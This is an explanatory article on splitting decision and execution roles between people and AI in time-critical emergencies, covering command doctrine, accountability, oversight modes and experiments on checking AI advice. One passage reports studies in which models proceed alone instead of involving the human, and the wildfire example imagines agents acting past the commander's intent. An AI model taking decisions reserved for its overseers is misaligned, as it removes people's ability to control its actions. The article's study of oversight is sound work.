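# Dividing strategic and operational roles between humans and AI in time-critical decisions, and who is accountable

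## What are strategic and operational roles, and why are they kept apart?

In an emergency, fire services, police forces, hospitals, airlines and armies all divide work to some degree between those who decide what to do and those who carry it out. The practice is much older than computers, and organizations designed their current arrangements for people, who can question each other at the time and explain themselves afterwards. But AI systems can now take either role, for example by recommending whom to evacuate or by dispatching the vehicles.

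Suppose a road tanker overturns and leaks chlorine a mile upwind of a primary school. The fire service's duty commander can send buses to take the 200 pupils away, or can keep them indoors, with the windows shut and the ventilation off, until the gas has passed. Each of these is a *course of action*, a complete option that specifies who does what, where, when and with which resources. The commander has the *strategic role*, which is to choose between them, and the fire crews, teachers and bus drivers have the *operational role*, which is to carry out the chosen one.

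People in the operational role also make choices, such as a teacher deciding which class boards first or a driver picking the lane. These choices are operational as long as they only settle how the evacuation happens. But a driver who finds the road blocked and takes the pupils back inside has replaced evacuation with sheltering, and so has temporarily taken over the strategic role, regardless of job title.

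### Gold, silver, bronze and the Incident Command System

British emergency services use three levels of command, called gold, silver and bronze. Under the College of Policing's *Command structure* (2026), the current guidance for police in England and Wales, the gold or strategic commander sets the strategy and any limits on tactics. The silver or tactical commander directs the response within those limits. Bronze or operational commanders follow silver's directions and control the people and equipment in one area or for one task. The College's older guidance, *Command structures* (2013), states that gold "should not make tactical decisions".

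In the chlorine leak, gold might set an aim (no child breathes the gas) and a limit (no crew enters the cloud without breathing apparatus). Silver would then choose between evacuating the children by bus and keeping them inside with the windows closed, and a bronze commander at the school gate would carry out that decision. So the strategic role is not simply gold's job, even though gold is called the strategic commander, because gold rules out some options and silver chooses among the rest.

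The American counterpart, the Incident Command System, grew out of a programme that California's firefighters began in the 1970s. According to *IS-700.b An Introduction to the National Incident Management System*, a training course from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), an Incident Commander sets the objectives and an Operations Section plans and carries out the tactics to achieve them. A Planning Section collects and evaluates information and prepares the Incident Action Plan, which records objectives, tactics and assignments. This system divides decisions differently from the British one. An Incident Commander who sets only the objective may leave the choice between buses and windows to the head of Operations, who also runs the buses. The Safety Officer is an exception to the division of roles, because this officer advises the commander but also has immediate authority to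 stop an unsafe act.

Neither system starts with separate roles. An American Incident Commander performs every staff function until someone else takes it on. In Britain, the first responders handle tactics at the start. Silver is usually in place before gold and sets priorities without waiting for a strategy. The force incident manager, a duty officer, may act as gold or silver. The roles are therefore least separate in the first minutes, when many of the urgent decisions have to be made.

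Armed forces use "operational" for a higher level of command than the British emergency services do. In JESIP's *Response Structure*, part of the emergency services' joint doctrine, operational commanders work at or close to the scene and implement the tactical commander's plan. In the U.S. Marine Corps' *MCDP 1-2* (1997), a manual on military campaigns, the operational level of war is the middle one, where commanders combine many tactical actions to serve a strategic aim. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) also places the operational level between the strategic and the tactical. An army officer who joins a flood response and asks for the operational commander may therefore expect a headquarters and instead find a sergeant working at the scene. The operational role in the chlorine case is close to the emergency services' sense, since it belongs to the people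 at the school gate.

### What the separation buys and what it costs

One reason to separate the roles is that nobody can attend to both at once. A firefighter who is sealing a valve cannot also follow the wind, the traffic and the number of free hospital beds, and a commander who starts fighting the fire can no longer direct the response. Commanders away from the scene also have an overview that nobody inside it has. The College of Policing makes gold responsible for ensuring that tactics are lawful and proportionate to the risk, which is hard to judge in the middle of the action. Specialisation is another reason, because some bronze posts, such as command at a chemical incident, require training that a good overall commander may lack.

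Unity of command is the rule that each person reports to only one supervisor. FEMA says this prevents the confusion that conflicting instructions cause. A bus driver who hears "go" from a fire officer and "wait" from a police officer will lose time working out whom to obey. As a guideline, FEMA says one supervisor can manage about five subordinates. When a response outgrows that number, the supervisor has to appoint more supervisors, and each added layer puts more people between those who make decisions and those who carry them out.

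All these reasons come from practice. FEMA describes its system as a collection of best practices from more than forty years of work, which is some evidence for the split but doesn't compare similar emergencies with and without it. The evidence for the split's drawbacks is of the same kind, and some of them can be inferred from the remedies that the doctrine prescribes. FEMA wants a briefing at every transfer of command, and wants all personnel to know that command has changed hands, presumably because responders have seen what happens otherwise. The College of Policing tells bronze commanders to watch the scene continuously and report changes to silver, which would be unnecessary if silver could see the scene. The people who carry out the plan have the local knowledge, and it reaches the people who choose the plan only if someone passes it on in time.

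Each message also takes time. In its older guidance, the College of Policing warns of "command paralysis", in which confusion about who does what leaves commanders unable to make or communicate decisions. The three-level structure prevents some confusion but can also create it. The College concedes that in complex operations the levels can become stretched and their responsibilities less clear.

A subtler loss can occur as information moves up to the decision-maker. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) describes a chain in which an analyst writes a careful assessment, an AI system summarises it accurately, a manager turns the summary into a briefing and an executive approves the recommendation. Even if everyone does competent work, the approval may rest on too little information because assumptions and doubts dropped out between the stages. Hill calls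 this *qualification attrition*. At the school, for example, a forecaster might report that the wind is steady but may turn within the hour. The summary keeps "wind steady", and the commander orders the pupils onto buses along a road that is safe only while the wind holds. Hill offers a theory and has not measured how often this happens. It can happen without AI, as Hill acknowledges, but AI can increase the number of summaries in circulation and the speed at which people combine them.

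### Four functions inside one decision

"Choosing" and "doing" are coarse terms, and engineers who study automation use finer ones. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. They distinguished four:

- acquiring information (sensors and callers report the leak, the wind and the number of pupils);
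- analysing it (someone estimates when the gas will reach the school);
- selecting an action (the commander decides on buses or closed windows);
- implementing it (drivers drive, teachers shut windows).

The strategic role centres on selection and the operational role on implementation. Acquisition and analysis belong wholly to neither, and analysis can settle a choice before the commander formally makes it. Suppose an analyst estimates that the gas will arrive in twelve minutes and that loading the buses will take fourteen. This estimate rules out evacuation, leaving the commander no option but to shelter the pupils. If the analyst had instead reported a range of twelve to twenty-five minutes for the gas, the commander would still have had a decision to make.

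Hill argues that an AI system that selects evidence, summarises disagreement or generates alternatives affects what people notice and compare, even if it has no understanding of the situation and no permission to decide anything. An organisation can therefore reserve the final decision for a person and still let a machine determine much of the outcome by shaping what that person considers. To identify who holds the strategic role in practice, one has to know who drew up the options and who supplied the numbers used to rank them, as well as who signs the order.

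The strategic role also continues after the order has gone out. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes *supervisory control*, in which a human sets the overall goals, monitors the work, and steps in when it goes wrong. There is some evidence that people are worse at stepping in when they no longer do the work themselves. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment in which people ran a dynamic control task with different parts automated. Automating implementation helped them most while everything worked normally, but when the automation failed, people who had been removed from implementation recovered less well. Automating the selection of options reduced their workload and improved their grasp of the situation, but raised performance only slightly. Results were worse when human and machine generated options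 together than when either did so alone. The experiment used one task and an older kind of automation, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to present AI systems. It is still evidence against the idea that people can hand over implementation without weakening their ability to make decisions. Each of the four functions can go to an AI wholly or in part, so there are many possible ways to share them.

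### Authority, responsibility, accountability, liability

When a decision turns out badly, people ask who was responsible, but "responsible" can mean several things. Suppose the duty commander orders the pupils to stay indoors. A contractor has wired the school's ventilation switch wrongly, so one fan keeps running after a teacher turns the system off. Gas gets in and several children fall ill.

The duty commander had *authority*, which is permission to commit people and resources to a course of action. The head teacher had *role responsibility* for the safety of the building. Role responsibility is a set of duties attached to a position, and it applied even though the head teacher was at a conference in another city and whatever influence they had on the event. *Causal responsibility* is how much someone contributed to what happened. The contractor had the largest share, and others, including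 the commander, had smaller shares. The chief fire officer was asleep at the time but had *accountability*, the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. The officer had to appear before an inquiry that could question the service's decision and recommend dismissals. The council that owns the school had *liability*, the legal responsibility to compensate or be punished for harm, and a court ordered it to compensate the families.

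Organisations usually try to give authority and accountability to the same person. In the police guidance of 2013, gold has overall command of the response to a major incident and ultimate accountability for it. Under the same guidance, a senior officer who holds none of the three command roles gains no authority from rank alone, but is accountable for any information or advice given to the commanders, even though someone else makes the decision. An inquiry cannot discipline software, so when the advice comes from a program, either a person answers for it or nobody does. Hill separates authority from accountability for a related reason. Many people and systems may contribute to a judgement that only a few people have permission to act on, and a list of contributors does not show who owes an explanation. Philosophers disagree on the further question of which contributor deserves the blame.

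### When time is short and the system is opaque

A decision is *time-critical* when its value falls sharply within seconds, minutes or a few hours, so that delay is itself a choice. High stakes alone do not make a decision time-critical. Deciding whether to build a school near a chemical plant is a grave matter, but the decision can usually wait a month without losing value.

In the chlorine case, suppose the gas will reach the school in twenty minutes, and loading the buses and driving clear takes fourteen. That leaves six minutes to collect reports, analyse them, choose, and get the order to the drivers. If the commander spends seven minutes on a second wind reading, the buses would meet the gas on the road, so the commander has in effect chosen to shelter the pupils, perhaps without noticing. The time available for checking excludes the time the action itself needs, so it can be far shorter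 than the emergency as a whole.

For the person who has to act, a system is *opaque* if they cannot find out, in the time they have, why it gave a particular output. People often treat opacity as a property of the software, as with a large neural network whose outputs even its developers cannot explain. But a system can also be opaque to its users because the vendor keeps the reasons secret, because only a statistician could follow them, or because the explanation takes too long to read. A commander with six minutes to decide cannot use a nine-page explanation, although a later inquiry can. Good records of a machine's reasons are therefore no evidence that anyone could have used them at the time.

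A NATO working group, cited by the National Academies, lists these matters separately. To have meaningful control over an AI system, a person needs freedom of choice, the ability to affect what the system does, time to engage with it, a sufficient understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict the system's behaviour. Better explanations would help with the last two, but they would not lengthen the six minutes, and reading a long explanation would use up some of that time.

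A commander does not always need to understand how the system works, either. Hill argues that an explainable system can still leave the person who approves an action badly informed if its caveats are lost before they reach that person. An opaque system can do less harm of this kind when the approver receives usable evidence about its reliability and limits. A commander who knows that a gas model has done well in flat country and badly in valleys, and who can see that the school is in a valley, has a reason to doubt the forecast without understanding the code. But someone has to have tested the model in valleys beforehand, and the result has to appear on the screen with the forecast.

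## Which of the two roles could be given to an AI?

Designers could divide the four functions between people and AI in many ways, but most proposals use one of four arrangements. An AI can inform people who then choose and act. It can recommend a course of action that people carry out, or carry out one that people have chosen. It can also do both under a person's supervision. A hypothetical emergency shows how these arrangements differ.

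A wildfire is moving towards a valley town of 900 people and will reach the first houses in about 75 minutes. The commander can evacuate everyone north on Ridge Road, which is wide but climbs through dry forest, or south on River Road, which crosses a single-lane bridge. The third option is to shelter everyone in the school, which has stone walls and stands among well-watered playing fields. Closing a road to incoming traffic and getting everyone out takes about 55 minutes, so the commander has about 20 minutes to choose. Crews must then block junctions, knock on doors and carry 40 care-home residents to minibuses.

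### One fire, four arrangements

If the AI only provides information, it maps the fire from drone pictures, estimates when the flames will reach each road and counts the cars in the streets. The commander works out the options and picks one. The software has the sensor readings, the crews know the bridge and the residents, and the commander gets information from both by screen and radio. The commander or any crew leader at the scene can stop the action. The commander spends most of the 20 minutes reading and reconciling reports.

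SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review that European science academies wrote for the European Commission, supports this use more firmly than any other. It finds that AI does best at well-defined tasks that involve processing a lot of data quickly. It also gives a reason to keep people involved in assessing the situation, since drone footage can show how far a wildfire has spread but not how much fine dust the neighbours are breathing. The drawback is that the commander still has to absorb all the information, and a more detailed picture may take longer to read. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) warn that a constant stream of alerts can overwhelm operators and delay their response.

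Now suppose the software simulates thousands of evacuations in a minute and recommends River Road. If the commander accepts at minute two, the crews start 18 minutes earlier than they had to, which could matter a great deal if the wind picks up. But the commander may not know the assumptions behind the recommendation, such as that each household leaves in one car. The crews are a second check, because a police officer who sees smoke on the bridge can hold the traffic whatever the software recommended. Even so, the commander may approve a recommendation that nobody at the command post can assess. SAPEA notes that human approval preserves human authority only where the person can understand and question the advice. Experiments are needed to find out whether people can do that in 18 minutes.

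When people choose and AI agents act, the commander can spend the full 20 minutes on the choice. Once the commander picks River Road, the agents change traffic lights and road signs, send phone alerts street by street and dispatch the minibuses. *AI is Here to Stay* (Kugler and Aichroth, 2026), a scenario exercise about future workplaces, describes AI in this position as "an intelligent executor of human strategic choices". Faster execution can also give the commander more time to choose. If the agents cut the evacuation from 55 minutes to 45, the commander has 30 minutes to decide instead of 20. People still have to do some of the operational work, such as carrying residents downstairs, which software cannot do.

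The problem is that the agents don't know why the commander chose River Road. They have only the order and their data. A human driver would guess that an order to use River Road doesn't include driving onto a burning bridge, but an agent might not. The commander also quickly loses the ability to stop what the agents have started. The commander can cancel an alert that is still in the queue, but people who have read theirs are already in their cars.

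If the AI has both roles, it picks River Road in the first minute, starts the alerts, and diverts traffic to Ridge Road when the bridge jams. This leaves nearly all of the 75 minutes for moving people, and the plan can change as the fire does. No doubts about the route are lost in a handover, because the same system chooses the plan and carries it out. A human supervisor watches and can override it, but must first notice that something is wrong, and may have only the system's own display to go by.

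People who no longer do the work themselves tend to recover less well when automation fails. Researchers call this the *lumberjack effect* and link it to growing dependence on the automation, according to the National Academies. Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that as automation becomes more advanced, the system needs the human more in a failure, but the human is less likely to have kept the necessary skills. In the wildfire, a commander who takes over at minute 30 also finds half the town already on River Road and can no longer choose between the original three options.

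### Fast work for machines, values for people

A common proposal is to let AI handle fast, routine execution and leave choices that involve values to people. SAPEA gives several reasons for leaving those choices to people: the values at stake in a crisis are abstract and hard to formalise, an AI cannot take part in democratic deliberation about them, and it is questionable whether an AI has any mandate to make such choices. Suppose that in the wildfire, Ridge Road would get most people out soonest, but the care-home minibuses, which take longest to load, would probably meet the fire. Sheltering would expose everyone to some danger. Choosing between the two means deciding how much extra risk to 860 people is acceptable to protect the other 40, which more data on the wind will not settle.

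The first half of the proposal is weaker because fast work isn't necessarily routine. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) describes an approach in which humans attend to urgent activities immediately and automation handles routine ones. It cites a 2010 study that found efficiency gains from such adaptive allocation in a real command-and-control setting. Sharma and Pursiainen, however, write that full automation may suit tasks that are low-risk *or* time-critical. The two recommendations therefore conflict when a task is urgent and the stakes are high.

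Specifying how urgent the task is resolves part of the disagreement. Sharma and Pursiainen's main example of full automation is balancing the load on a power grid within milliseconds, which a person is physically too slow to do. A wildfire commander with 20 minutes has time to act. Speed alone therefore settles the question only when people cannot act in time. The choice between the roads is urgent, unusual and moral, so a rule that gives urgent decisions to machines and moral decisions to people would assign it to both.

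Some designers reverse the proposal and put the AI in charge of the plan. *Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) starts from a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that working together tends to help when the human is better than the AI at the task and often hurts when the AI is better. Tang and colleagues suspect that the harm comes from leaving the human to coordinate the work. In their design, the AI breaks the task into steps and calls on a person, much as it would call software, when it needs an ability, information or permission that the person has. In the wildfire, it would ask the officer at the bridge whether a loaded minibus can cross, ask the commander to accept or refuse the risk to the care home, and send a crew to carry residents out.

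Tang and colleagues tested an AI in the leading role with 32 people, half of whom planned trips while the other half outlined stories. Each person spent 15 minutes with a system that led the work and could call on them, and 15 minutes with an ordinary assistant that they directed. Travel plans averaged 87% for accuracy with the AI in the lead and 73% with the ordinary assistant. AI leadership also reduced mental effort in story writing, but the reduction in travel planning was not statistically significant. Some participants felt "carried along" by the guidance. That does little harm when planning a holiday, but a commander who felt the same way could answer every question correctly without ever looking at the plan as a whole. The experiment also did not separate the effect of AI leadership from that of good questions, which a system under human direction could ask too. Tang and colleagues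 say that the results may not extend to higher-stakes work.

Other evidence gives some support to letting the AI assign the work. *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* (2025), a review, cites a 2022 study in which AI systems that delegated tasks to people often got better results than people who delegated to AI. But this design depends on the AI involving people when it should. *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026) reports tests of four models on tasks where either the AI or the human could have the shorter route to the goal. GPT 5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.8 27B always started by acting themselves when their own route was shorter or the two were equal. When the human's route was shorter, they involved the human 82.5% of the time and otherwise went ahead alone. These are sensible habits if the aim is to finish quickly. However, route length has no bearing on who should accept a risk to the care home, and an AI that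 keeps the work whenever the routes are equal will make some decisions that a commander should have made.

### What the published frameworks rest on

Sharma and Pursiainen offer the most explicit scheme for matching human oversight to risk, response time and the consequences of error. It has four modes:

- *Fully automated*: the system acts without routine human involvement, as in grid balancing.
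- *Human on the loop*: the system acts while a person supervises and can override it, as in steady operation and predictive maintenance.
- *Human in the loop*: the system cannot act until a person approves, as in restoring a service where an error could cause major harm.
- *Human in command*: people set the goals, the safety limits and the thresholds for escalation, and the system works within them, as in a crisis.

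A wildfire is a crisis, so under Sharma and Pursiainen's scheme the commander should be "in command", which means setting aims and limits, as a gold commander does. The scheme doesn't specify who picks the road, so a town could follow it faithfully and still let software choose between Ridge Road and River Road, provided that people had written the limits. Because the scheme allows several modes to run at once, one could add human approval for the choice of road, but the person applying the scheme would have to decide whether to do so. Sharma and Pursiainen built the scheme from the literature, EU law and technical standards, and did not test it.

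SAPEA distinguishes three of these modes, leaving out "in command". It advises against relying on AI for moral trade-offs, for situations that depend on local context and for crises unlike anything in the training data. The advice is sensible, but a small group produced it in under six months. SAPEA also says there appears to be "no evidence as yet on adequate control levels" for crisis management, so how much control people need remains unclear. It disagrees with Sharma and Pursiainen about whether the EU's AI Act permits full automation of high-risk tasks.

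SAPEA also criticises schemes of this sort, including the four functions of Parasuraman and colleagues, for assuming a single operator in a stable setting. In a crisis, many people and machines interact, and giving more tasks to AI can make things worse if nobody has planned how they depend on each other. In the wildfire, an agent that reopens Ridge Road to relieve the bridge may send cars towards a crew felling trees there.

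In *What to Automate, When, and Why?*, Dert, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) try to capture such interactions in an agent-based model, a simulation in which many actors follow simple rules and affect each other. Information passes through a repeating cycle of sensing, analysis, sharing and decision-making, and automation changes how fast and reliable each stage is and how much the actors trust it. In a minimal version, performance varied with the degree of automation, how far ahead the forecasts reached and the trust settings. Because these results follow from rules the modellers wrote, they can help a planner see which assumptions matter, but they are not evidence of how real fire crews behave. The model is also not independent of SAPEA's advice, since Tina Comes, one of the modellers, chaired the SAPEA working group.

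*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. The survey covered 45 tasks from everyday life and work. When asked how much of a task an AI should do if it could do all of it, respondents answered "the entire amount" 15% of the time and "none" 16% of the time. On a five-point scale, they trusted human workers (3.41) and human-AI teams (3.43) more than an AI alone (3.02). Many wanted the AI to do the work while they kept the decision. For example, one respondent wanted it to find times for an appointment but ask before confirming any.

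Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favour this kind of "bounded autonomy", but their own coding supports this less strongly than one might expect. In the written answers they could classify, respondents asked the AI to carry out the task itself 48% of the time, but explicitly kept review, approval or the final say for the human only 8.8% of the time. The others may have taken human oversight for granted. The survey also covered no emergencies, and in an evacuation the people at risk are not the ones who delegate. The residents of the valley never agreed to let the software or the commander choose their road.

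Nobody seems to have published an experiment that compares teams that divide choosing and acting between people and AI with teams that do not. The closest is *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), in which 248 people used an agent built on a large language model for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then executed it, and the researchers varied how much the user took part in each stage. User involvement could fix imperfect plans and mistakes in execution, but it also raised mental load, lowered people's confidence in their decisions and made some plans worse. Plausible plans also misled users into trusting the agent when it was wrong. This is useful evidence that taking part in either stage has drawbacks. But the agent always drafted and executed the plan, so the experiment cannot show what happens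 when the roles are assigned differently. The older experiment on partly automated control tasks did automate selection and implementation separately, but it involved no crew to direct.

Reviews of the field don't fill the gap. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 experimental papers into five types of team, which differ in features such as who leads and how members depend on each other. They doubt that findings transfer from one type to another. Domfeh and Dancy (2025), in *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios*, grouped 51 studies under decision support, coordination of tasks and resources, trust and transparency, and simulation and training. None of those headings separates the studies by who chose and who acted. Researchers could test this directly by giving teams in each of the four arrangements the same simulated fire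 and the same AI, closing the bridge halfway through, and counting how many people get out.

### Can choosing and acting be separated?

All of this assumes that there are two separate roles to assign. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, recall Suchman's old argument that plans are resources for action and do not determine it in detail. For example, the order "evacuate by River Road" leaves open which street goes first, whether a car with a horse trailer may use the bridge, and whether to turn back a father who is driving in to fetch his children. The last of these is as much a moral decision as any the commander will make that day. If AI agents control the barriers, an AI makes that decision, even though the town has formally reserved all moral choices for people.

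However, preparing the options can determine the choice, as the gas estimate did in the chlorine leak. The three options in the example all treat the town as one unit. A fourth option, which might be better than the others, would send 860 people out by Ridge Road and shelter the 40 care-home residents in the school. If the software that drafts the list omits this option, the commander will probably not think of it in 20 minutes.

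I think these examples show that the split is imperfect. They don't show that it is useless.

A bus driver who turns back, as in the chlorine leak, has clearly changed the course of action. The division only has to be clear enough that an agent or a driver knows when to hand a decision back. For example, the commander might let the agents reorder the streets but not change the road, and require them to check back when the queue at the bridge exceeds ten minutes.

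Neerincx and colleagues recommend preparing such arrangements in advance, through "plays" (rehearsed patterns of coordinated action, as in sport) and explicit agreements about who may do what. SAPEA reports a related idea from the literature on human control, that people should define the situations in which a system *ought* to operate as well as those in which it can. Both take work before the fire starts. They also take time during it, because every question referred back to the commander under these limits leaves fewer minutes for the evacuation.

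### What is the human for?

Li and Zhao object that "keep a human in the loop" does not specify what the human is supposed to do there. "Refer complex cases to the commander" is similarly vague, since it defines neither what counts as complex nor what the commander should look for. They propose naming the variable that the human must resolve.

To find the missing variable, Li and Zhao compare a case in which a rule worked with one in which it failed, and look for the smallest difference that explains the change. Suppose the town's rule is to use River Road when the wind is from the north. It worked in one fire but failed in another with the same wind, because the campsite was full and caravans blocked the bridge. The missing variable is the number of towed vehicles. In the next fire, the software has a specific gap to fill, because that number is known to matter but its value that night is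 not known. Li and Zhao call this gap a *suspension*. If a camera can count the caravans, no human is needed. If only the campsite manager knows the number, somebody has to telephone the manager. If the answer takes judgement, such as whether frightened owners will agree to leave their caravans behind, the commander has a definite question to answer instead of a general duty to oversee.

This improves on an approval button, though Li and Zhao propose the method without testing it in an organisation. It relies on past failures, so it offers little protection the first time something new goes wrong. It also works better for facts than for values. The commander cannot look up how much risk to 860 people is worth taking for the sake of 40, and the method does not answer that question. But it does raise the question while there is still time to think about it. A commander whose screen reads only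 "River Road: approve?" may never realise that the question exists.

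## Can people short of time check an AI's recommendation?

The software recommends River Road two minutes into the wildfire, which leaves the commander about 18 minutes to check the recommendation. Whether that is enough depends on what information comes with the advice, when the advice arrives and how close the commander already is to a decision. Researchers have measured some of these effects in medicine, where people often have much less time.

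### Two minutes per patient

When a badly injured child reaches hospital, the doctors leading the trauma team must decide quickly whether the child needs a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested whether AI support improves these decisions. They recruited 35 surgeons, physicians and other trauma-trained clinicians from six American hospital systems. Each worked through 12 simulated cases, built from real patients' records and chosen because the right treatment was hard to judge. In each case, an audio recording averaging 91 seconds gave the ambulance crew's report and then the examination findings. Participants could answer at any point until 30 seconds after the recording ended.

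Three of the cases had no AI support. In another three, a display gathered the findings as the voice reported them and marked the abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the display also gave a risk estimate and a recommendation about each treatment after the recording ended. The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control how often it was wrong. Each participant received nine correct recommendations and three incorrect ones. Participants knew that the system could make mistakes, but not how many.

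The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high when clinicians saw both information and recommendations as when they had no AI (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). At that ratio, a clinician who would be right 55% of the time unaided would be right about 69% of the time. Information alone gave an odds ratio of 1.26 compared with no AI, which was not statistically significant. The direct comparison between the two displays was not significant either (odds ratio 1.44, interval 0.96 to 2.14). The experiment therefore supports giving clinicians the full display rather than no AI, but it is still unclear whether they need the recommendation as well as the information. Neither display measurably slowed them down.

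The timing of the answers suggests that few participants checked the recommendations thoroughly. In about half of the decisions, participants gave a first answer before hearing any of the examination findings. They later changed only 11% of their answers. In 134 of the 408 decisions that came with a recommendation, the participant moved on to the next case before the recommendation appeared. When participants had answered wrongly and then saw a correct recommendation, they switched to the right answer in only 15 decisions and kept the wrong one in 51.

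This stubbornness also protected people from bad advice. After seeing an incorrect recommendation, participants abandoned a right answer only twice and kept one 29 times. Mastrianni and colleagues found that the recommendation's correctness had no significant effect on participants' accuracy. This result is less reassuring than it sounds because their test included decisions in which nobody saw the advice. Their counts imply that when the advice appeared in time, 65% of decisions were correct after good advice and 51% after bad advice. This gap is also hard to interpret because the researchers gave bad advice only on borderline decisions, which people get wrong more often anyway.

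Final answers chosen while the recording was still playing were right 64% of the time in the cases with recommendations and 55% of the time in the cases with information alone. The two displays worked the same way until the recording ended, so the recommendation cannot have guided those answers. Some of the difference arises because early mistakes that participants corrected after seeing the recommendation are not counted, but there were only 16 such corrections, too few to explain all of it. Part of the apparent benefit of recommendations may therefore be chance.

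Eighteen clinicians said they had considered the recommendations, and several valued having to stop and think when the advice contradicted them. Twelve ignored the recommendations. One surgeon found a contrary recommendation "discomfiting" and objected that nobody had explained how the system was trained. But when the researchers surveyed 19 physicians before building the display, 17 wanted recommendations and only three wanted information about the model's performance. Physicians may not ask for evidence of reliability until a recommendation contradicts their own judgment.

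Several participants feared that overriding the system could cause distrust within the team or legal trouble. A surgical resident worried about going against a machine that had presumably learned from the best standard of care, but admitted having "no idea how accurate it is". Few worried about the information display, which one participant called "pretty objective", although such a display also selects and emphasises information. This one did not show which examinations the team had yet to do, so a short list of abnormal findings could mean either a stable patient or an unfinished examination.

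### Advice before or after a first judgement

Earlier experiments help explain why the clinicians changed their minds so rarely. Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI's prediction of students' performance before they made their own. People with more time were more likely to move far enough away from the AI's prediction when it was wrong. In a 2023 study, Cao and colleagues gave people advice on spatial reasoning and counting tasks only after they had reached a first answer. More time made people more likely to change their answer and accept the advice.

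In both experiments, people short of time stayed closer to whatever came first, even though having more time led to less agreement with the AI in one and more in the other. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that this was *anchoring*, in which people adjust too little from a starting point. If so, showing the advice first risks giving its errors more weight, while showing it last risks having people ignore it when it is right.

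Swaroop and colleagues tested when to show AI advice in a task about choosing medication. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first answered faster than people who saw it after making an initial judgement or who got a mix of early, late and no advice, and they were about as accurate. This favours early advice when time is short. However, the participants in all three experiments were not experts in their tasks, whereas a trauma surgeon can draw on experience of similar cases.

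*Cognitive forcing* makes people think before they see a recommendation by requiring them to wait or commit to a provisional answer first. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, reports that in experiments such methods slightly reduced people's reliance on wrong advice but did not significantly improve their performance. Participants also liked these methods least. According to Mastrianni and colleagues, forcing can make people less willing to accept advice whether it is right or wrong, which would explain why it does little for accuracy. It also uses up time in an emergency.

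In trauma care, there is an unavoidable trade-off between giving an AI's recommendation early and making it accurate, because the AI receives most of its information when the team does, or later. The team can still change course if the recommendation comes at the start, but it will be based on an ambulance report and a few vital signs. A recommendation made after the full examination will probably be more accurate, but by then the team may have already sent for blood.

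Stress adds a further problem, which online experiments can hardly reproduce. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which paramedics treated a cardiac patient under high stress. They still carried out well-rehearsed checklist actions, but they communicated less well and remembered less of the case. If this holds more widely, people under pressure are more likely to check a recommendation when the check is a drilled step, such as calling the bridge before approving River Road, than when they are told to think critically about the advice.

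### A good detector and an unchanged result

Even an accurate warning may not change what people do. In a randomised trial in Copenhagen (Blomberg and colleagues, 2021), software analysed live emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. Dispatchers saw its alerts in some calls but not in others. The software detected cardiac arrests well, but dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more cardiac arrests than those who worked without them.

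Such an alert can help only in calls where the dispatcher would otherwise have missed the arrest or noticed it too late. In those calls, the dispatcher has usually formed a different impression based on what the caller says, and must abandon it because of an alert that gives no reason. False alarms also take up the dispatcher's attention. The trial shows why a detector's accuracy on recorded calls is a poor guide to what will happen in a control room. It does not prove that the alerts were useless, since a real improvement can be too small for a trial to detect.

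The 25 American emergency medical clinicians whom Hou and colleagues interviewed had related concerns about technical reliability, losing professional autonomy and systems that add steps to their work. Interviews cannot show whether those fears are justified, but they suggest that some crews will distrust new recommendations. The literature on *automation bias* describes the opposite problem, a tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Both problems could easily occur among different people on the same control room shift.

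### Explanations help when they are quick to verify

A common remedy for blind trust is to have the AI explain its recommendations. But experiments on this have produced confusing results, and some found that explanations made people trust the AI even more when it was wrong. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. For this purpose, they argue, it is largely irrelevant whether the explanation faithfully describes the AI's reasoning.

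The paper's main example is a maze. If an AI reports that there is a way through but gives no explanation, the user must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, the user can trace it and quickly see whether it crosses a wall. Finding a path may require searching the whole maze, but checking one takes time proportional only to its length. Computer scientists study other problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check.

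Most explanations in the literature instead list the factors that influenced the AI most, or highlight the words in a text that counted towards its conclusion. In the wildfire, such an explanation might show that wind speed contributed 40% to the choice of River Road and traffic 30%. This would tell the commander something about the software, but not whether the bridge is open. A statement that the route depends on the bridge being clear is cruder but more useful, because the commander can check it with one call to the officer there.

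Fok and Weld compared 29 results from published experiments, looking for cases where a person and an AI together outperformed either one alone. In 24 of them, people could not use the explanation to verify the AI's recommendation. The team failed to beat its better member in 21 of those 24. It succeeded in the other three, but did just as well when given only the AI's recommendation and confidence score. In the remaining five results, the explanation did allow verification, and the team outperformed both the person and the AI. However, Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations counted as verifiable, and they built their theory from results already published. Few of the tasks, which included mazes, trivia and predicting income, resembled an emergency.

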